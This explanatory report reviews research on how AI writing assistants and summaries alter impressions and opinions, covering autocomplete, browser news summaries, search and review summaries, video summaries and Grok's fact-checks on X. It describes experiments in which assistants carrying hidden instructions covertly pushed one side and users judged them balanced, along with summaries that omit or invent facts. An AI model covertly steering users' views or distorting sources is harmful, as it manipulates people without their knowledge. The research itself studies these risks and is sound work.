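A positive δ means the candidate seems more extreme than the writer, and a negative δ means it seems more moderate. The system multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 if δ was negative, then chose the candidate with the smallest result. The weights are the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of change.

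Suppose the writer's own text would score 70. A candidate at 78 has a δ of 8 and a penalty of about 5.5. A candidate at 60 has a δ of −10 but a penalty of only 4.5, so the system chooses it, even though it is further from 70. The formula also fails to penalize a candidate at 30, because it is as far from the midpoint as the writer's text, even though its position is the opposite. The bullet points make such a reversal unlikely, but a real product would need a separate check for it.

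Reranking cut the extremity effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, from 58.9% of the time with the unmodified AI to 48.8%.

The likely reason is that the chosen paragraphs had also lost some of what writers liked. Reranking reduced the AI's boost to perceived confidence by 27.3%, to clarity by 26.9% and to knowledge by 16.7%. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of .60) and clearer (.52). Reranking removed more of the AI's boost to the qualities that were more closely correlated with extremity.

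The school post discussed at the start shows how this can happen. Changing "AI might be a useful tool" to "AI is a useful tool" makes the sentence shorter and clearer, but it also makes the writer sound more certain and the position stronger. Restoring "might" reverses all of these effects.

Some of the correlation may come from the ratings themselves, since a reader who is impressed by a paragraph may score it highly on everything. That can't explain why writers liked the reranked paragraphs less, because the writers never saw the ratings. The system selected paragraphs for stance alone, and one that also rewarded clarity might lose fewer users. Until someone builds one, the ten-point drop can be attributed only to this method. A company that adopted the method would lose some user approval, while much of the benefit would go to readers, who don't choose the tool.

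### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether the altered impressions affect what readers do and believe. Both used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study, each made up of a writer's own text and the AI-assisted version. In half the pairs, readers had rated the two texts very differently across the 20 scales (high distortion), and in the other half very similarly (low distortion).

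In the fourth study, 802 readers played a trust game. For each of four paragraphs, they received 20 pence and could give any part of it to the author. They believed that the author would get three times the gift and could send some back, so a larger gift showed more trust. In fact, the researchers paid every reader a fixed return of one and a half times their gifts. The game tests whether people stake more money on AI-assisted writers, and whether any such advantage is larger in the high-distortion pairs. A difference would matter because both texts come from the same person, and using AI did not make that person more trustworthy.

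To measure persuasion in the fifth study, Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 readers for their position on a proposition before and after they read a paragraph about it. Each reader saw four political paragraphs and one on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs or lighthouses, to measure how much answers drift without an argument. The researchers then compared how far each kind of text moved readers towards the position it argued for, in the high-distortion and low-distortion pairs.

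A larger advantage for AI-assisted texts in the high-distortion pairs would not prove that exaggeration persuades. "High distortion" counted changes on all 20 scales, including welcome ones in clarity and information, and a paragraph may persuade people because it contains better reasons. The originals may also differ in quality from pair to pair, and an AI has more room to improve a weak text than a strong one. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary how extreme a paragraph sounds while keeping its arguments and clarity the same.

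## How biased autocomplete changes the writer's own opinion

Röttger and colleagues asked writers for their opinions before showing them any AI text. Autocomplete acts earlier, suggesting words while a person is still working out what to say. If the suggestions favour one side, they could change what the writer believes as well as what they publish.

### Writing about social media with GPT-3

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether biased autocomplete changes writers' opinions, using 1,506 Americans. On a mock Reddit page, participants wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. They could accept it word by word with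 the tab key. In one of these groups, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

A separate panel of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains some of the effect, because people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most. But those who took four to six minutes shifted too, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

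In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half as much as it shifted the views people expressed in their writing.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but the researchers couldn't measure how much any one person's opinion changed. Afterwards, they asked participants what they had believed beforehand, and even these recalled opinions leaned slightly towards the assistant's side.

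### Standardized tests, fracking and the death penalty

Several of the same researchers studied the question again with newer models and more contentious issues. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

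In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. As Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. One comparison group wrote unaided, and another read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

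The survey used a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had used the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written unaided. That average shift could mean, for example, that nearly half the group moved one step and the rest didn't move.

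Autocomplete also moved attitudes more than the list did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of its influence comes from people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing. The comparison shows that the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect, but it is weaker evidence about the act of writing, because a person can skim a list and forget it, while a suggestion appears at the cursor just when they need something to say.

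Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. In the 2023 experiment, however, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If that also happened here, they started out further from the AI's position than the control group, and comparing the two groups would understate the AI's influence on them.

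The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", for example, the assistant completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants' opinions shifted from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group's did not. This fills the gap left by the 2023 study and shows that the effect extends beyond a mild topic like social media.

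Few people noticed the bias. Science News reports that about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied the assistant had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues had found that only 10% of people noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their own view, and 30% when the suggestions opposed it.

### What people do while co-writing

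In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between the first suggestion and the finished text. They had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then played back each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so that part of the study re-examines old data and is not a replication.

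The suggestions appeared when people paused to think about what to write next. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer who began typing fast to keep the assistant from interrupting. Reading the suggestions took time. According to the logs, people with an assistant got about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one.

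Once a suggestion appeared, writers mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is easier than asking what they think. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A debate like this one has true points on both sides, so an assistant that supplies only one side's points can steer even a writer who accepts only true statements.

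Writers then adapted the suggestions they accepted. One, unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" and supported other accepted sentences with personal experience. People who disliked the suggestions also responded to them. One participant found them too positive and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still determined the topic.

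Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything. One argued that the AI had not influenced their essay because they had rejected some of its suggestions. But writers could only choose among the ideas the assistant showed them. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the power of news organisations to influence which issues people think about.

The logs support the comparison. Addiction and distraction, for instance, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people wrote with it, about half of it in their own words. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. This figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because autocomplete continues what a person has already typed, so someone writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying.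 The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments, told Dolan that they were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. She named three candidates:

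- **Cognitive dissonance.** People feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't quite believe, so they adjust the belief to match.
- **Self-perception.** People work out their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour. Someone who has just written four sentences against fracking may conclude that they oppose it.
- **Biased scanning.** Writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when the survey asks for an opinion.

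Jakesch and colleagues also considered ordinary persuasion, in which people change their minds because they learn something new. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, partly because the text favored the AI's side from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually. That argument isn't convincing, because a writer's opinion may not change at the same time as the text. The comparison with the fixed list is a better reason to think that something besides the information affected writers' opinions.

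The dissonance and self-perception accounts have trouble explaining why opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. If these people wrote what they would have written anyway, they had no new behaviour to justify or learn from. The accounts could still apply, because the interviews showed that people who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to write about its topic in their own words. Biased scanning is a simpler explanation, since reading the suggestions may be enough to keep one side's arguments in mind.

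How long the change lasts probably depends on which explanation is right. If the AI's arguments are only easier to recall for a while, attitudes should drift back as other arguments return to mind. If writers revised their beliefs to fit their essays, the change could last longer, especially if they drew on events from their own lives.

### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Debriefing's failure is also an ethical problem, because experimenters rely on it to undo the effects of misleading participants.

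Warnings do reduce persuasion by chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a language model that tried to change their political views. A short warning that such models may have motives to persuade and may present one side selectively cut the change in attitudes by about half. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that ChatGPT was biased against their own party before it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. The strongest version of this warning reduced the effect of the correction by 28%.

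The wording of the warnings doesn't clearly explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that naming a hostile party worked better than mentioning an unspecified bias, but Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning worked about as well as one that revealed which side the AI would take.

A likelier explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot. Transcripts from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment show that people who received the strongest warning wrote more and pushed back harder. Autocomplete gives writers no opponent to answer, and the suggestion becomes part of their own sentence. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed were already rejecting suggestions they disagreed with, so if warned to be careful, they would have thought they already were. Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that spotting a bad suggestion is a different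 skill from noticing that one's whole sense of a problem has shifted.

Another disadvantage of debriefing is that it comes after the writer has filled an essay with reasons, some from personal experience. Learning that the assistant was biased doesn't make those reasons less convincing.

The second experiment divided its participants among four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared beside the suggestions as people write. Bhat and colleagues propose changing the interface instead, for example by putting suggestions in a sidebar rather than at the cursor when they could alter a writer's stance. Neither idea has supporting evidence yet. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the initial idea is his.

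### From the experiments to ordinary products

All these experiments measured attitudes soon after people finished writing, and nobody knows whether the shifts last for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with chatbots about politics made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. But talking to a chatbot is different from writing with autocomplete, and losing confidence in a position is different from moving towards the other side.

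Repeated use of biased autocomplete might strengthen its effect on opinion, or people might write about the issue too rarely for it to matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a sixth of the shift that Jakesch and colleagues found after a single writing task. Chatbot users don't have to write the arguments themselves, so the result may not apply to autocomplete. Still, the autocomplete experiments required everyone to write about a political issue, and most emails aren't about political issues.

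The researchers also made their assistants biased on purpose. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side. To achieve this, Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because with only one the model began to agree with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view. An ordinary autocomplete tool without such instructions will therefore tend to follow a writer who has a clear opinion, and any bias from its training should matter more for undecided writers. That bias may not even push them to one side, since heavy chatbot users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues wrote more neutral essays.

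The findings apply more directly to a company that wants its writing tool to favour one side. Jakesch and colleagues biased GPT-3 without retraining it. They added two short instructions that users could not see, and most users thought the resulting suggestions were balanced.

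## AI summaries of news, search results and videos

Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet have built-in AI that can summarise the open page. A reader who uses it on a news story gets a model's wording in place of the journalist's, and may never read the original. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 41,331 of these summaries with the 13,777 political articles behind them. The summaries were mostly accurate, and on average they were less partisan and less angry than the articles. These results are more reassuring than those for rewritten posts.

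The articles were published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in all three browsers, triggered the standard summary function and saved the result. The audit therefore tested the products as people use them, whereas most of the editing experiments sent their own instructions to a model. Xia and colleagues had to drop two other sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, so the averages exclude both sites.

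### How accurate the summaries are

To measure accuracy, Xia and colleagues had a language model split each summary into sentences and compare every sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. Accuracy hardly differed between left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets.

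A human annotator also read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 with some inaccuracy. Many of these were harmless. One summary correctly called two stock indexes Indian, a detail that wasn't in the article, and another corrected the article's error in a book title. The most common fault was attributing a claim to the wrong people. For example, one rights advocate had predicted that about 200 immigration agents would carry out pre-dawn raids in Chicago, but the summary attributed the prediction to "rights advocates and local officials". Even small errors like this can matter, because they make a view seem more widely shared than it is.

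Only nine of the 880 sentences (about 1%) contained a made-up claim, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten had one. Most sentences were accurate, but most summaries contained at least one that the article didn't fully support. The article fully supported every sentence in 42.1% of Comet's summaries, 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's. The same browsers would look much worse in a study that counted summaries with any fault.

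Xia and colleagues contrast their findings with two less favourable reports from 2025, one by the BBC and one by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Those studies asked AI assistants questions about the news and found factual errors, distorted sources and missing or incorrect attributions. An assistant answering a question has to find, choose and combine sources, and it can make mistakes at each step. A browser summarising an open page already has the only source it needs. Both sets of findings can therefore be correct, and the browsers' good results don't carry over to AI search answers or to tools like Ask YouTube, which also have to find their material.

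### What happens to slant and tone

Xia and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate the political slant of each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one. The browsers reduced anger more often than slant, toning it down in 56.1% of the summaries of angry articles and introducing it in only 2.3% of the summaries of articles without any. They reduced fear less often than anger, in 21.2% of the summaries of articles that expressed it, and introduced it more often, in 11.7% of the summaries of articles that didn't.

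When an article was unclear, its summary was also usually clearer, but more than three quarters of highly engaging articles got a less engaging summary. By contrast, models asked to improve a post made it more emphatic, so testing one feature reveals little about another, even if both use the same model.

The percentages for slant probably overstate the change. In a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2's ratings matched a human annotator's 80% of the time. If it wrongly rates a neutral article as slanted and then rates the summary correctly, the mistake counts as a reduction in bias. Comparing the overall shares of neutral ratings avoids most of this problem, and suggests that Edge made the news noticeably more neutral while Comet barely changed it. GPT-5.2 rated 60.8% of the articles as neutral, compared with 74.8% of Edge's summaries, 67.9% of Chrome's and 62.7% of Comet's.

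The browsers treated the two main parties differently. On average, they gave more neutral summaries to 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans, but to only 22.6% of articles critical of Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% for favourable articles and 33.3% for critical ones.

To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles alongside their summaries. Favourable articles often expressed their stance through upbeat wording or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Critical articles were often about a specific failing, which a summary has to mention to convey the story. This explains the gap for Republicans but not why Democrats had none. The researchers point out that criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, so it disappeared when the AI shortened the text. In the full sample, 27% of anti-Democratic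 articles were also pro-Republican, while only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

The explanation is plausible, but 20 articles is a small sample, and Xia and colleagues say only that it accounts for the asymmetry "at least partially". Edge may also be biased itself. It reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, a gap that Chrome and Comet did not show. Edge usually opened its summaries with a phrase such as "Here is a clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones.

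Despite this asymmetry, the summaries were on average slightly less negative towards Republicans than the articles were, because the sample had five times as many articles critical of Republicans as favourable to them. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average stance towards Republicans, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix, was −0.24 in the articles and about −0.2 in each browser's summaries. The average for Democrats rose by a similar amount, from −0.10 to between −0.07 and −0.06, so the directional bias was slightly positive for both parties. The summaries would still remove more slant for someone who mostly reads pro-Republican articles than for someone who mostly reads anti-Republican ones.

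Averages across all topics also hide shifts on particular issues. Among summaries of neutral articles about gender or diversity programmes, 14% leaned left and 3% leaned right. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. On Israel and the Middle East, the browsers toned down left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones (45% against 33%). The direction of edits to posts also varied by topic, so a browser that is balanced overall could still affect what readers learn about a single issue.

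### How a summary misleads without a false sentence

The accuracy figures, including the 82.8%, measure precision (the share of the included material that is correct), not recall (the share of the important material that is included). A summary made up of one true but trivial sentence would score 100% despite leaving out everything important.

A summary with poor recall misleads people because they expect it to contain the most important points. If a report on a new medicine describes serious side effects and a summary leaves them out, readers will reasonably assume that the report found none worth mentioning, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

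Xia and colleagues found milder cases among 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three browsers. An MSNBC article discussed the "DOGE dividend checks", payments that American taxpayers had been promised, over 20 paragraphs that gave context, quotes from both sides and the arithmetic. The summaries began by saying that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. Another article first reported that firefighters had brought a fire under control, then described how it started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so readers learned of the outbreak first. In both cases, the facts came from the article and only the framing changed.

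Omissions are also harder to catch than errors. A reader can check a false sentence against the relevant passage in the article, but finding an omission means reading the whole article, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Many people won't do that. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow.

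### How search summaries change opinions

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries influence the people who read them, which the browser audit did not measure. The 2,004 participants viewed mock search pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control group's pages had none. The summary appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page.

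The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more favourable views, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| What changed | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25* | −0.27* |
| Intention to act | +0.09 | −0.21* |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 | −0.23* |

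Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, slightly more than biased autocomplete did in the 2023 experiment on social media. The comparison is rough because the issues and questions were different. Still, an AI's framing can evidently affect people's attitudes even when they don't write anything.

The results for policy support are less clear. Summaries about harms reduced support, while those about benefits had no detectable effect. But when Xu and colleagues compared the sizes of the two effects directly, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .097), so summaries about harms may not be more persuasive than those about benefits.

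Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than summaries in the middle, by 0.17 standard deviations for summaries about harms and 0.10 for those about benefits. Only the difference for harms was statistically significant. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries about benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the issue and among people who trusted AI.

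An accurate summary of a product's harms should make people less favourable to it, so a change in attitude does not by itself show that a summary misled anyone. The experiment shows how much a one-sided summary can change people's attitudes, but not how often real search engines produce one. The browser audit suggests that strongly slanted summaries of ordinary news are rare, though search summaries combine several sources and could differ. Health questions are also less tied to party loyalty than subjects such as immigration, on which readers may be harder to persuade.

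### Whether people see the summary or the source first

Placement had a larger role in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Each person first saw the product description, then either the AI summary or some of the customer reviews, and finally the other. At every stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it.

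The summaries and reviews could be positive or negative independently of each other. The researchers made each negative summary by reversing the claims in a real positive one, so that a camera with fast autofocus became one with slow autofocus. This kept the style and length the same.

AI summaries shifted people's ratings, and negative summaries shifted them more than positive ones. The summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position and, unlike the summaries, could overturn a first impression. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. So an AI summary doesn't necessarily outweigh the material it condenses if people go on to read it.

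Wang and colleagues controlled what people read first, while Xu and colleagues used a search page, which people could read in any order. People could skip the top and start with a familiar website, which may be why placement mattered less in their study. Wang and colleagues also asked for a rating after each stage. People may have been reluctant to change a rating they had already given, so the measured advantage of coming first could be too large.

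Participants said they found the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even in some cases where the summaries had influenced them more. Writers using autocomplete also tended to deny that it had affected them. Surveys that ask people whether AI summaries influence them will therefore probably underestimate the effect.

A summary can also change a decision when people read it instead of the original. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the original, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. A faithful summary should lead to roughly the same decision as the original, so the gap suggests that the AI changed the message when shortening it. The effect may be smaller for political opinions, which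 people usually hold more firmly than opinions about a product they have just encountered.

### Videos

Summarising a video can be harder than summarising an article, because important events may happen on screen without anyone describing them. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this with two animated clips from memory research. In each, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips are nearly identical, but one has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

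SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. They asked for neutral, factual accounts without speculation. Nineteen summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and each contained seven to 21 mistakes. Some added vehicles or pedestrians that weren't there, and one stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

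The prompt required at least 300 words about a 25-second clip, which may have encouraged the models to pad their answers with invented details. But the length requirement can't explain why they left out the collision. The sample was small, and Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, so the figures don't give a general error rate for AI video summaries.

A larger test produced better but still poor results. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) evaluated AI summaries of 120 clips. Of the summaries, 64.2% included every legally relevant event visible in the video and 55% had no factual errors, but only 37.5% met both standards and earned the top rating.

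#### How a summary changed viewers' memories

Sim and colleagues then tested how a mistaken summary affects people who have seen the video. Participants watched one of the clips and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and took a memory test. Some read a summary with the correct road sign, and the others read one with the wrong sign. The researchers created the incorrect summary by editing AI-generated text, so the experiment tested a realistic error chosen in advance rather than the mistakes the models had made on their own.

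One question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. People who had read the accurate summary answered correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read the misleading one. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. People answered correctly 96.6% of the time when asked whether the scene took place by day or at night, so they hadn't simply forgotten the clip.

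The gap of almost 39 percentage points combines two effects, because the accurate summary gave readers the right answer just as the misleading one gave them the wrong answer. A rough calculation can separate them. Suppose that a share *f* of readers answered according to the summary, and that the rest relied on their memory of the video and were right with probability *a*, whichever summary they had read. Then

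*f* + (1 − *f*)*a* = 0.836 for the accurate summary

(1 − *f*)*a* = 0.448 for the misleading summary

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *f* = 0.388, and *a* is about 0.73. On these assumptions, about two in five people relied on the summary, and the others were right almost three quarters of the time.

The calculation doesn't show how the summary affected those two in five. Some may have had a correct memory that the summary replaced. Others may have missed the sign and learned about it from the text. Still others may have remembered the sign vaguely and trusted the written account more. The summary distorted a memory only in the first group, but all three groups would give the same wrong answer as witnesses.

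The timing probably made the effect stronger. SmarterArticles reports that in 1978 experiments with similar scenes, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues found that misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the test than right after the event. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary in the same session as the test. A road sign is also a minor detail, and viewers of a political debate may remember a candidate's main promise much better.

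PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment that found a weaker effect. People who read misleading AI summaries of articles had slightly more false memories than people who received accurate information, but the difference could have been due to chance. Conversations with a misleading chatbot had a clearer effect. This experiment and the road sign study used different material and tests, so the effect of summaries on memory is less certain than the road sign result suggests.

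In the experiment by Sim and colleagues, telling people that an AI wrote the summary made no difference to the distortion, and neither did their trust in AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026). A label identifies the source of a text, but readers would need to know which detail was wrong.

#### Summaries on video platforms

Most people who read a summary on a site like YouTube haven't watched the video yet, so the summary can't distort their memory of it. The greater risk is that they skip the video and never learn what the summary left out. The design of the summary may affect how many people go on to watch. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* distinguishes factual recaps from summaries that withhold key information to create suspense. A good recap can save people from watching videos they don't need.

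The collision study tested chatbots, so its results don't necessarily apply to YouTube's own summaries. Many political videos are mostly people talking, so a transcript would contain most of the substance. AI should therefore summarize an interview better than a silent event, though a transcript won't convey sarcasm, a crowd's reaction or what a protester is doing in the background. Footage from a demonstration would be hard to summarize for much the same reason as the collision.

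Keeping a summary connected to its video can make omissions easier to notice. *VideoTrail* (2026) presents a tool that uses AI to organise a single video into levels of detail, so that viewers can judge which segments are relevant and decide where to look next. The AI may still pick the wrong segments, but the tool encourages people to go from the summary to the footage.

### Comment threads

A summary of a comment thread tells readers what other people think, so an error in it directly distorts their picture of public opinion. Wang and colleagues report that Govers and colleagues found AI summaries of social media threads led people to see polarised threads as balanced.

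A summary can misrepresent a debate without making any false statement. Suppose that 90 people in a thread support a new cycle lane and 10 oppose it, while another thread is split 50 to 50. "Some commenters welcome the cycle lane, while others object" is true of both. A reader of the first thread's summary will overestimate the opposition, and a supporter may wrongly feel that their view is controversial. Calm wording can also misrepresent the tone of a debate. If the two sides have spent the thread insulting each other, a polite list of their arguments leaves out the hostility.

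A summary could show how lopsided the cycle lane thread was by giving the percentage of commenters on each side. However, this could also make readers more likely to agree with the majority. When Govers and colleagues displayed the percentage of commenters who agreed, people conformed more to the majority view. Percentages can also mislead because the people who comment on a post are rarely a representative sample of the public. A summary could state accurately that 90% of commenters support the cycle lane when most residents oppose it.

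## Grok's explanations of other people's posts on X

X offers two ways to have Grok explain someone else's post. The "Explain this post" button returns three short bullet points to the reader who pressed it. Tagging @grok in a reply produces a public answer in the thread.

Studies of how people use Grok on X have focused on its public answers because researchers can collect them. The audit that found a political tilt instead tested the button that explains posts, using instructions xAI had published.

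### What people ask Grok in public

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 public requests and Grok's replies to them. The sample runs from 7 March 2025, when X introduced the feature, to 28 May. About 80% of the requests were replies to existing posts. A language model sorted them all by purpose:

- 36.6% asked for information, such as who was in a picture.
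- 17.8% asked Grok to check whether something was true.
- 12.5% drew Grok into a debate, for example by asking who was right.
- 4.4% asked it to explain, summarise or translate specific content, perhaps because the button already did some of this.

Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges, more than any other subject. Most users in the sample (76.8%) appeared only once, which Bobek and colleagues take as a sign that use is widespread but shallow. However, some of these people had probably asked Grok other questions that the sample missed.

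In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked only at requests to verify a post. They drew a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true". After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts.

The researchers recovered Grok's answers for 24,439 of the posts and used Claude to classify the answers. Grok judged 40.0% of these posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. It therefore confirmed 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Two people who classified 100 of the answers themselves rarely disagreed with Claude about clear verdicts, though Claude classified more answers as mixed than they did.

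The even split shows that Grok doesn't simply agree with or reject every post people ask about. It doesn't mean that half of all posts on X are true, because people mostly ask about posts they doubt. Claude also classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and in spot checks, some people had tagged Grok to mock the poster.

It is harder to say whether Grok's verdicts are correct. Wack and Warren gave a sample to Perplexity's model, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes. They also cite a study by Renault and colleagues, in which professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that evidently left much room for disagreement. Grok-3, an older model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another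 (59.3%).

Grok's answers often give readers no specific source to check. Only 30.4% linked to a source or named one, another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

### How Grok's reach compares with Community Notes

X also adds context through Community Notes, in which contributors write notes on posts and rate each other's notes to determine which ones appear. Of the 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check, 84.4% had no note and only 3.3% had one on display. In the 2025 sample, Bobek and colleagues found that only 10.0% of the posts that people asked Grok to verify had a note, and 2.2% had one that raters had found helpful enough to display.

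Grok was also much faster. Its median response time was 2.68 minutes in the 2025 sample and 59 seconds in the 2026 sample, while displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Unlike notes, Grok can also publicly confirm that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming the accuracy of posts in the 2026 sample, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing under a post.

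Yet most of Grok's public answers reach very few people. The median reply in 2025 was shown 44 times and got no likes. A displayed note is attached to the post, so later readers see it without asking. If a post is shown 100,000 times after its note appears, the note is shown as often as about 2,300 median Grok replies combined.

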